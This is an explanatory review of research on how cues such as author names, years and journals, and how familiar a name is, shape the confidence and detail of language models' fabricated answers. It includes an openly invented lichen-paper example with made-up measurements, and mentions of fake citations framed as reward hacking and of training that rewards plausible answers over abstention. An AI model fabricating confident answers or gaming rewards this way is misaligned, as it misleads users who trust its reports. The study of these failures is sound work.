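# How partial cues and familiar names affect the confidence and detail of language models' fabricated answers

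## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue the text it is given. Most people use one as a chatbot. When a question falls outside what the model learnt, it often answers anyway, in the same even tone as its correct answers. Researchers usually call such answers hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT offered a statistical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it did not know.

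A narrower question is how the wording of a request affects an invented answer. People who ask about a paper or a court case often include a name, a date or a journal. These details help identify the paper or case without containing the answer. They may also make an invented answer more confident and detailed, and this effect may depend on how often the name appeared in the model's training data.

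The following exchange is invented, as is the paper it concerns, a study of how lichen spreads across slate roofs. A user first asks a model what the study of lichen on slate roofs found. The model might reply that it cannot tell which study the user means, and add a few general remarks about moisture and shade. If the user then names an author, Tarnbeck, the model might reply that Tarnbeck showed that lichen spreads faster on north-facing roofs. If the user also gives a year and a journal, 2014 and the *Journal of Ecology*, the model might report that Tarnbeck surveyed 62 roofs over six years and measured growth of 2.3 millimetres a year on north-facing slate against 1.4 on south-facing slate. The model has no source for these measurements, because the paper does not exist and the user supplied only a surname, a year and a journal title.

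### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes the question and whatever it has already written, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It adds either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on "Paris". After "Tarnbeck began the survey in", it may be spread thinly over twenty or thirty years. The model still picks one, and the resulting sentence looks as confident as the one about Paris.

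The spread matters most at the start of an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy at each token position in answers to trivia questions by a small open model, Llama-3.1 8B. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on one. It peaked at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards. The first token's entropy alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer did. Later tokens mostly complete what the first one began, so a model whose probability was spread over a dozen surnames can start one of them and then finish it with high token probabilities, whether or not the name is right.

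What a model has learnt is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no step in this loop looks up facts in a table. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the weights to predict the next token of existing text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Models master spelling and grammar because these follow patterns that recur throughout the text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model may never learn someone's birthday but can still write a well-formed date.

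Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from this. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. It will rarely get country capitals wrong, because they all appear many times. The bound applies to a simplified setting, and later stages of training are meant to remove such errors, though they remove only some of them.

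All this concerns closed-book answering, in which a model works from its weights alone, without search or documents. The name comes from an analogy in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which compares a system with access to outside text to a student taking an open-book exam, and a system without it to a student taking a closed-book exam. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every model tested became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage with the answer, even though the passage came from the model's own training data. Closed-book answering is also better for isolating the effect of a cue. A search for Tarnbeck's paper would find nothing, and Jung and Gonen noticed in *PhantomBench* (2026) that searching the web first often helps commercial chatbots decline questions about things that do not exist.

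### What goes into the question

An entity is a named thing that a question is about, such as a person, a paper, a place or a software package. Tarnbeck's paper is an entity even though it is invented.

A partial cue is a piece of identifying information in the question that does not contain the answer. "Tarnbeck" is a partial cue in a question about what the paper found, but not in one about who wrote it. The cue level is the number of partial cues in a version of a question. The versions in the lichen example have cue levels of zero, one and three.

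Other experiments use the word "cue" more loosely. Sok and colleagues supply the first token of the correct answer, which gives part of it away. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked models to support their answers with at least two academic citations, a request that identifies nothing. Still, that experiment shows how much wording can change a model's output without any change to its weights. The request raised the estimated share of replies with a fabricated or unsupported citation from 34% to 74% in open models that had gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In models that had only been pretrained, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, though those models seldom cite anything.

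Prevalence is how often an entity or fact appears in a model's training data. Few outsiders can count this directly, so researchers use proxies such as citation counts, since a paper with 5,000 citations presumably appears in far more training text than a paper with five. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 reproduced the bibliographic details of computer science papers almost word for word when the papers had more than roughly 1,000 citations.

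The entity prior is what a model predicts about an entity from its name and usual associations, before it recalls any particular fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The answers included "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". Every title and year they gave was wrong, but all the titles would suit someone who works on the theory of machine learning, as Kalai does. His name seems to have helped the chatbots guess the right field but not recall the actual title.

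### What a cue can change in the answer

A fabricated answer is one whose content the model invented, whether or not the thing asked about exists. The 62 roofs and the dissertation titles are examples. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, define such text as having little or no grounding in the training data, and distinguish it from false text. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false, but a model that makes it may be repeating something its training text stated as true. A fabricated answer can also be right by luck, since a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

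A cue can affect an answer's accuracy, confidence and specificity, and a test has to measure each separately. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer being right. Experimenters estimate it from token probabilities, from how well repeated samples agree, or from statements in the model's output such as "I am 90% sure". Specificity depends on how many checkable claims an answer contains and how narrow each one is. In an example from the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, "September 30" is more specific than "sometime in autumn". The Tarnbeck reply with the growth rates is far more specific than the remark about north-facing roofs, and it could be worded with either hedging or certainty.

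*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four open families stated higher confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. When one answer of each kind was compared, the fabrication had the higher stated confidence roughly two times in three. Repeated sampling can give a different result. Agrawal and colleagues asked models several times, in separate sessions, who had written a given reference. GPT-4 and other models often gave conflicting author lists for references they had invented, and often gave correct lists for real ones. The same fabricated answer could therefore count as confident when measured by stated confidence and uncertain when measured by repeated sampling.

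Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Whether a rise in confidence is a fault depends on calibration. If a cue raises both average confidence and accuracy from 40% to 60%, the model has made good use of the cue, but if accuracy stays at 40%, the extra 20 points of confidence are overconfidence.

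A partial cue may be harmless if it helps a model recall a fact it has stored, and models store more facts than they manage to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the source text up to the point where the fact appears. That text does not contain the answer, so it serves as a series of partial cues. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet unless they could reason at length first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked without the surrounding text. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of context, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but counted as recalled only if it succeeded on four differently worded questions. Even so, some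 of those errors look like ones that an author's name or a date might correct.

Experiments with stronger cues also suggest that a cue helps recall only where the model has stored something to recall. Across 16 open models, Sok and colleagues found that supplying the correct first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) gave models the opening of a word they had failed to produce in 21 attempts. The cue could elicit real words, but almost never the made-up words in the test. Because these cues supply part of the answer, the results are weak evidence of how much a surname or a journal title would help.

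Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know, as when the model in the lichen example could not tell which study the question meant. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. In OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 22% and 24%. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, compares three frontier models, and two of them still guessed at almost every question they could not answer correctly. Frequent abstention also has a drawback, because it leaves many questions unanswered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all the questions.

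Abstention also makes average confidence harder to interpret. If a cue leads a model to give tentative answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, average confidence falls even though the model fabricates more. Comparisons across cue levels therefore need to report the abstention rate alongside average confidence.

### Three kinds of test entity

An invented entity is one made up for a test, such as Tarnbeck's paper. They show a cue's effect on fabrication most clearly because the model has no facts about them to recall. A cue therefore cannot raise accuracy by improving recall, and any confidence it adds to a factual answer is unwarranted.

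When a question is about a real but obscure entity, such as a paper with eight citations, the author's name may help the model recall information from its training data, or it may only make a guess sound better informed. The only way to tell which happened is to check the answer against the paper.

Some questions ask for an obscure fact about a famous entity, whose name appears in the training data far more often than the fact does. One SimpleQA question, for example, asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna, the nineteenth-century Mexican general and president, was vice president. A model's many associations with Santa Anna may supply a plausible answer even if it never learnt the dates. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) treats this case separately from questions about unknown subjects. It examines whether a model invents an answer when the subject is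 unknown, and whether the invented answer is of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, when the subject is known but the attribute is not.

Models can treat fictitious and obscure entities differently. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models identically worded questions about fictitious and little-known real artworks and research papers. The real artworks were by minor artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to abstain on the fictitious items and guess at the obscure ones. The researchers hypothesize that models learn enough about an obscure item in training to make a guess worthwhile, but not enough to get it right.

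Jung and Gonen seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They built 62,411 non-existent concepts by recombining pieces of real names, and they argue that such concepts can stand in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare concepts and 0.31 with those on common ones. But two rates can rise and fall together while one stays well above the other, so this result may be compatible with the gap in *HalluHard*. The models also differed, as Jung and Gonen relied mainly on small open models for this comparison. For a test of cues, it is safer to assume that a fabrication rate measured on invented papers does not carry over to obscure real ones.

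Models also do not reliably abstain when asked about invented entities. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports results for 17 models on prompts about software that does not exist. The models fabricated answers to 94% of the prompts about invented packages for npm, the main library collection for JavaScript, and to 33% of those about invented Java interfaces.

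## Why a cue might raise confidence without adding knowledge

When a cue helps a model recall a stored fact, the increase in confidence is justified. But a cue could also raise the model's confidence in at least four other ways without adding to its knowledge. Several of these may influence the same answer, so a test has to change the question in ways that affect only one of them.

### Five explanations and their predictions

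If a cue helps real recall, accuracy should rise along with confidence, and only for real subjects that appeared in the model's training data. The cue should have no effect when the paper is invented, and the wrong author's name should not help when the paper is real. Some evidence suggests that vague questions do get more wrong answers. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, analysed 369,837 questions from 13 question-answering datasets. GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each question, and the researchers sorted the questions into three risk categories by how many of the six answers were wrong. Questions that lacked specificity had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier category, but questions with excessive detail also had 1.3 times the odds. The presence of a named entity had no measurable association with risk. These are correlations across different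 questions, so they cannot show what happens when someone adds a name to a particular question.

A detailed question also implies that its subject exists. For example, "What did Tarnbeck find?" takes for granted that Tarnbeck studied something. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and they call a listener's habit of going along with it accommodation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses accommodation to help explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. If implied existence is what raises confidence, the same details should raise it less in a question that leaves existence open, such as "Did anyone called Tarnbeck ever publish on lichen?"

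Jung and Gonen found a large difference of this kind in some models. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted only 5% of invented entities as real when asked outright whether each one existed, but gave an answer for 80% when asked where the entity was or took place. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern on invented technical terms, accepting 14% as real but supplying a date for fewer than 1%, although a question about a date also presupposes that the term exists. The strength of a presupposition can also matter. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy with reasoning switched off fell from 59.5% to 44.9% as questions presupposed a claim more strongly. Qwen3 8B's accuracy with reasoning switched on stayed between 67% and 69%.

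A familiar name might raise confidence by itself if a model treats a question as answerable because the name appeared often in its training data. Researchers have also looked for a signal of this familiarity inside models. If familiarity has this effect, one famous name should raise confidence more than several obscure details. Replacing Tarnbeck with a well-known ecologist leaves the cue level unchanged, so any rise in confidence would have to come from the name. But a famous name also brings more associations, which might help the model guess the answer. Asking a question those associations can't help with, such as how many pages the paper has, would separate the effect of familiarity from that of the associations.

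A model can guess details from a cue's associations. The name *Journal of Ecology* suggests fieldwork and growth rates, whereas a building journal might suggest cracked slates and repair costs. If these associations are what raise confidence, the invented details should change with the journal, and repeated samples should agree more closely as the cues narrow the options. Some guesses will be right, so a small rise in accuracy is not enough to establish recall. The answers must be more accurate than guesses someone could make from the same cues without having seen the paper.

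The model may also be complying with an apparent request for precision, since a user who supplies an author, a year and a journal seems to want an equally precise reply. If so, a demand for exact figures should have the same effect with no names in the question, as Naboulsi's request for two citations did, and explicit permission to say "I don't know" should weaken it. The model might also express doubt about its figures when asked about them separately. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a strong form of compliance, in which models went along with illogical medical requests despite having the knowledge to challenge them. Complying is easier with Tarnbeck's paper, because the model has stored nothing that contradicts the request.

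### From details to existence, and from existence to contents

People who give an author, year and journal have usually copied them from a real reference, so these details are evidence that the paper exists. Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is.

The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a model receives 2,000 questions about papers, half of them about papers that do not exist. Before anyone looks at the wording, the probability that a question's subject exists is 0.5. Full details appear in 60% of the questions about real papers and in 5% of those about unreal ones, which makes 600 detailed questions about real papers and 50 about unreal ones. The probability that the subject of a detailed question exists is then 600 out of 650, or 0.92. With E for existence and D for full details, the same sum is:

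P(E | D) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.92

Training on text in which detailed references nearly always belong to real papers could lead a language model to respond as if it had done this calculation, even if it hasn't.

It is a mistake to apply the 0.92 to the paper's contents. Suppose the model can recall the findings of 3% of obscure real papers, and the details don't improve its recall. Ignoring lucky guesses, its chance of answering a detailed question correctly is 0.92 × 0.03, or just under 3%. Before the details, it was 0.5 × 0.03, or 1.5%. The details justify a little over one extra percentage point of confidence in the findings, so a model that reports Tarnbeck's growth rates with 92% confidence is overconfident by about 89 points.

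For famous papers the same mistake matters little. If the model can recall the findings of 95% of them, its chance of being right is 0.92 × 0.95, or about 87%, which is close to 92%. A model that treated existence as a sign that it could answer would therefore do well on heavily cited papers and badly on obscure ones. An experimenter can test for this by asking the model, at each cue level, how likely the paper is to exist and, separately, how likely the findings it stated are to be right. If the paper is invented, added details may justify a higher first estimate but cannot justify a higher second one.

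Language models now produce complete references to papers that do not exist, and people pass them on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that four large collections of research papers took in 146,932 invented citations in 2025. They measured how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before chatbots, and assumed that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The Library of Virginia estimates that 15% of the reference questions it receives by email are generated by ChatGPT, and some of these include invented citations (Vergano, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*).

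If full details appeared in 30% of questions about nonexistent papers, they would raise the probability that a paper exists only to 0.67. A famous author's name may also be losing value as evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references had 69% more publications than authors in comparable real citations.

### Is it reasonable to assume that the subject exists?

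Most questions are about things that exist, and a model that challenged every one of them would be tiresome to use. A test full of invented papers penalises the assumption that the subject of a question exists, which works well almost everywhere else. If the experimenter also attaches a full reference to every question, whether the paper is real or invented, the details the model relied on are no longer evidence that the paper exists.

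This objection has good support. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 8% to 21%. Earlier collections of search queries and forum questions had 21% and 25%. They then compared ways of getting models to check presuppositions, and the methods that caught more false ones also tended to reject more true ones. On a set of claims about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. When the researchers weighted the scores for a 13% share of false presuppositions, simply answering the question did best. Watson and colleagues likewise found that a presupposition in a question had almost no association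 with wrong answers.

However, on ordinary questions Wang and colleagues scored only whether the model wrongly corrected the user, so a fabricated finding from a real paper would have received full marks. Their result is a good reason not to challenge every user's premises, but not a reason to invent a paper's contents. A librarian can accept that Tarnbeck's paper exists and still say she has not read it.

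The problem also seems to occur outside artificial tests, since Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented concepts were correlated with those on rare real ones. A model asked about a rare real paper is right to assume that the paper exists, but if it has no memory of the findings, it can answer only by inventing them. Questions about such papers are therefore a fairer test than questions about invented ones, though the answers take more work to check.

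### Why a base model guesses at all

This would matter little if models declined to answer whenever they lacked the fact. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues (2025) derived gives a mathematical reason why a base model, which has only been pretrained, will not do so reliably. The bound rests on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

Suppose a moth trap catches 100 moths, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch. If you take out one moth at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 99 belongs to its species. So about 20% is also a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next moth will belong to a species not yet in the catch.

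Birthdays in training text work in the same way. If 20% of the examples concern a person whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Guesses at these are nearly always wrong, so a model that answers as readily as its training text does will get about 20% of all the questions wrong. In full, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability:

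error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term containing N, which can be large, allows for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million.

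The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a narrower sense than the gap between confidence and accuracy. It compares the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above a certain threshold with the total probability of those same answers under the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would have a large δ and make no errors. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues hold that such errors are inevitable only in base models.

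The theorem also assumes that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, so an author's name could never help a model guess. Real subjects are less random. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to statements that the training data make plausible without settling whether they are true. A model that draws on such statements produces truths and falsehoods in proportion to how probable they are, so if each statement is as likely to be true as false, half of those it produces are false. An author's field may make some findings plausible in this way, in which case the cue would improve the model's guesses but leave many of them wrong.

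This explains why models invent answers better than it explains why they are confident in them. A model that knew nothing about someone's birthday could give every date a probability of 1 in 365 and still satisfy the theorem. Its guess would probably be wrong, but it would have little confidence in it. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, trace confident errors to limited memory. They treat the model as judging whether a statement is among the facts it has stored. A model without enough memory to store each fact in full can recognize all of them and still accept some false statements with equal confidence. Similarly, a doorman who remembers only the first two letters of each guest's surname will admit every guest, but also a few strangers whose surnames begin with the same letters.

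Guo and Li prove a similar result for a model with limited memory. When true statements are rare among plausible ones, the model minimizes the usual training loss by giving high confidence to every fact, the same high confidence to some falsehoods, and none to the rest. Small models that they trained on random strings showed this tendency. In their setting the model has seen every true fact, whereas the errors Kalai and colleagues describe come from facts it has not seen. If Guo and Li are right, models will confidently fabricate some answers even without a cue, so a test can isolate a cue's effect only if it also asks each question with no cue.

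Later training could teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this binary grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. Under this grading, a guess with a 3% chance of being right earns 0.03 points on average and an abstention earns none, so always guessing gives a model the highest expected score.

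This is an argument from incentives, with no experiment that trains models under different scoring rules to support it. It also implies that models should guess at every cue level, since a guess has some chance of earning a point on even the vaguest question. On its own, it cannot explain why a model would decline the question about lichen on slate roofs but answer once it had Tarnbeck's name.

### A theorem about a study that may not exist

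Mason and Anand argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that a certain kind of honesty is impossible for any model whose response depends only on the question. In their example, a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay, which gives the model two partial cues, a name and a year. An honest model would give the study's conclusion if Yamamoto published it and abstain if no such study exists.

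Suppose honesty requires a model to give the study's conclusion at least 90% of the time in the world where the study is real, and to abstain at least 90% of the time in the world where it isn't. The question is the same in both worlds, so a model that responds to the question alone has the same probability of each response in both. To meet both requirements, its probabilities of giving the conclusion and abstaining would have to add up to at least 180%, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any required rate above 50%. More cues would not remove it, because a user can attach a journal and a title to a nonexistent study as easily as to a real one.

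The argument is weakest where it assumes that the model would have the same probabilities whether or not Yamamoto published the study. A model's weights depend on its training text, which depends on what happened in the world. If Yamamoto had published the study, the training data might well have included its abstract and later papers citing it, and the weights would have been different. A model trained in that world could answer while a model trained without the study could abstain, even though both were given only the question. Jung and Gonen's results show some of this, since many of the models they tested abstained more often on invented concepts than on common real ones.

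The theorem does apply where the two worlds would have produced the same weights, for instance if the study appeared after training ended or was too obscure to affect them. Consistent with this, Jung and Gonen found that models decline questions about obscure and non-existent things in similar ways. They sorted abstentions into five types, such as expressing uncertainty or asking for more context. In the median model, about 9% of the abstentions on rare concepts would have had to change type to match the mix for invented concepts, compared with more than 40% to match the mix for common ones.

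But in these cases Mason and Anand's definition of honesty is too strict, because it requires the model to give the conclusion of any study that exists, including one it has never encountered. Saying "I don't know" in both worlds would be honest in the ordinary sense, but it fails their definition in the world where Yamamoto published. Their proof therefore does not show that a model must fabricate an answer.

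A second theorem concerns training and also applies to models that can search for documents. If checking an answer takes more resources than a supervisor has, a fabricated conclusion looks the same to the supervisor whether or not Yamamoto's study exists. It therefore earns the same reward in both cases, and training on that reward cannot teach the model to tell them apart. Mason and Anand add that supervisors who cannot check usually prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which would train models towards compliance.

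The proof considers only the reward for answers that nobody can check. A model might also train on questions that supervisors can check, learn from them when to abstain, and apply that to the rest. Mason and Anand also exclude training data that people prepare in advance, already knowing the facts. For example, a developer who invents a thousand studies knows without checking that any findings a model reports from them are fabricated, and can reward the model for abstaining.

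## Choosing entities and estimating how well the model knows them

When an author's name makes a model more confident about a real paper, the interpretation depends on how well the model already knew the paper, which an experimenter can only estimate.

Two papers from 2022 showed that language models do badly on rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al.) found that models answer a question more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al.) found a similar pattern using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for prevalence.

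### Counting how often a name appears

Where developers have published a model's training text, searching it gives the most direct estimate of how well the model knows an entity. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of public training data for OLMo, a family of language models. Indexing the text took a week on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and the project used about 100 terabytes of storage.

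They then compared these counts with Wikipedia page views, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put entities in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They had drawn 5,000 entities of each type and kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. The average correlation was 0.755, but a proxy that sorted every entity into the right group and ordered each group at random would score 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.41 for the most mentioned entities and 0.10 for the least mentioned. Entities within a group have similar counts, which lowers these figures somewhat. Even so, page views look adequate for telling famous entities from obscure ones and nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones.

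As an alternative, Mozafari and colleagues had the larger OLMo model judge which of two entities was more popular, for every pair of the same type, and ranked the entities from its judgements. Among the least mentioned entities, this ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the counts, which is weak but three times the correlation for page views. The comparisons took millions of prompts. They are also poorly suited to testing cues, because a model's judgement of popularity may reflect how familiar the name is to it, and familiarity is one of the explanations being tested.

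For open models, a measure that takes less work is the probability a model gives to the tokens of a name without any other context. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) computed this for 22 models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* and found an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views, ranging from 0.51 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. However, common words and surnames have high probabilities regardless of how well the model knows the entity, so an unknown James Baker could outscore a well-known mathematician with a rarer name.

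Ambiguous names distort direct counts too. Wikidata, where Mozafari and colleagues got their entities, lists "us" as a name for the United States, so they had to filter out such aliases before counting. In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) discarded the films and songs whose names appeared in more than 6,000 Wikipedia articles. Otherwise, articles about monarchs might have counted as mentions of the band Queen.

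A more basic problem is that a name can be common in training text while the fact in question is rare, as with Santa Anna's vice-presidency. Ni and colleagues estimated both frequencies for questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. For the name, they counted the language editions of Wikipedia with an article on the film, song or player. For the fact, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the correct answer. The second count predicted accuracy better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The three models were GPT-3.5 and two small open ones, all now old, but there is no obvious reason why newer models would learn a fact from text that mentions the subject without the answer.

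### Proxies for academic papers

A paper's citation count is a convenient proxy for how well a model knows the paper. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) compared citation counts with two other measures, Google search hits and counts in open training corpora, on a sample of about 6,000 papers.

Search hits were erratic because short titles match unrelated pages. A search for the title "Is this tragic or comic" together with its author, H. White, returned 49.3 million results, although the paper has no citations. Zhong and colleagues therefore dropped the highest fifth of the hit counts in each citation bracket. The remaining counts averaged about 3 in every bracket up to 64 citations and 282 for papers with more than 4,096. Search hits are therefore no evidence that a paper with 50 citations is more prevalent than one with a single citation.

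The corpus counts had a different weakness, in that they depended on how a paper's title was formatted. In OLMo's training text, the title and first author of a paper with more than 4,096 citations appeared together 661 times on average. When the researchers capitalised every word of the title in their search, the average fell to 18. In every lower citation bracket, more than half the papers had no matches. Papers with 2,000 citations must appear somewhere in several trillion tokens, in another format or with a line break in the title. A count of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model has never encountered a paper.

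Citation counts are stable and easy to look up, but they sometimes mislead. Zhong and colleagues used counts from September 2025, and some of those citations may have come after a model's training ended. GPT-4o also made more errors on materials science than on physics, although the sampled papers had similar citation counts. The researchers suggest that more materials science papers are behind paywalls or in files that are hard to convert to text.

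A reference list repeats a paper's title and authors but not its findings, so citations are probably a better guide to whether a model knows who wrote a paper than to whether it knows the answer to a question like "What did Tarnbeck find?"

### Error rates by citation count

Zhong and colleagues used citation counts to test how well models know who wrote a paper. From 10 million records, they assembled 1.92 million English-language papers published up to 2019. More than a third had two citations or fewer, and only 178 had more than 4,096. A random sample would have contained almost no highly cited papers, so they divided the papers into eight fields and 13 citation brackets and drew up to 100 from each combination of field and bracket, for a total of 9,108 papers.

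GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given each paper's title and year and asked for its authors. Every question had the same two cues, so the results show the effect of prevalence but not of adding a cue. The prompt also required the models to return only a list of names, so a model that did not know the authors had no way to say so. The error rates may therefore be higher than for a chatbot that can decline.

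The error measure counts both invented and missing names. If M is the number of correct names, H the number of invented ones and U the number of real authors the model left out, then:

error = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

If a paper has five authors and the model lists five names, three of them correct, then two names are invented and two authors are missing. The error is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 2), or 0.57. If the model had listed only the three correct names, the error would have been 2/5, or 0.40.

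For papers with up to 2 citations, the error was above 0.98 in all three models. For those with more than 4,096, it was 0.36 in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a regression that controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations cut the odds of error by 34–36%.

At that rate, each doubling of citations cuts the odds of an error by 35%. If the error is 0.99 at one citation, which is odds of 99 to 1, twelve doublings to 4,096 citations reduce the odds to about 0.56 to 1, an error of 0.36. This matches GPT-4o's result for the most cited papers. The estimate is less accurate for papers with moderate citation counts. At 1,024 citations, it gives an error of 0.57, but GPT-4o's error for papers around that level was between 0.73 and 0.82. Its recall improved very little over the first several hundred citations and then improved quickly.

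An experimenter who wants papers that a model can recall may therefore need ones with thousands of citations. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* put the threshold for accurate details at roughly 1,000, but the model in that study recommended the papers itself, so it could choose ones it recalled. All three models that Zhong and colleagues tested have successors, which may recall less-cited papers.

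For single-author papers, the models listed an average of 2.5 names, 2.3 of them invented. The average was 3.1 names in medicine, where papers usually have several authors, and 2.1 in mathematics. The models seem to have inferred a plausible team size from the title, an example of the entity prior. For papers with eleven or more authors, they listed ten names, seven of them invented.

Models also named some of a paper's authors more reliably than others. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. Many texts cite a paper by its first author alone, so the frequency of the particular fact may again matter more than the fame of the paper.

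### Recognising authors the model cannot recall

Zhong and colleagues argue that GPT-4o had learned a good deal about the least cited papers, although an error of 0.98 suggests that the models had learned nothing about them. They gave GPT-4o the same 9,108 titles, each with four lists of authors to choose from, one correct and three containing random names from the same field. For papers with up to 2 citations, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Correcting for the 25% expected from guessing gives (0.842 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 79%.

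If the wrong lists contain random names, GPT-4o might pick the right list only because it associates one of the authors with the topic. In a harder version, each wrong list kept the first author and replaced one of the others with a real collaborator of that author. If the paper had only one author, the wrong options were three of that author's collaborators. Recognition of the least cited papers fell to 53%.

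| Citations | GPT-4o's error when listing authors | Recognition among random teams | Recognition with one collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.99 | 79% | 53% |
| 17–32 | 0.97 | 93% | 66% |
| 129–256 | 0.93 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.73 | 98% | 87% |
| Over 4,096 | 0.36 | 100% | 95% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the errors are failures to retrieve knowledge the model has. But the lists may contain clues to the answer. Real co-authors often share a country or a speciality, whereas random names from a whole field usually don't, so the correct list may be the only one that looks like a real team. In the harder version, if each of the three wrong lists replaces a different author, the correct list has the most in common with the others. A model could use either pattern to choose correctly without knowing the paper. Showing GPT-4o the four lists without the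 title would reveal how much of its score came from such patterns, but the researchers do not report this test.

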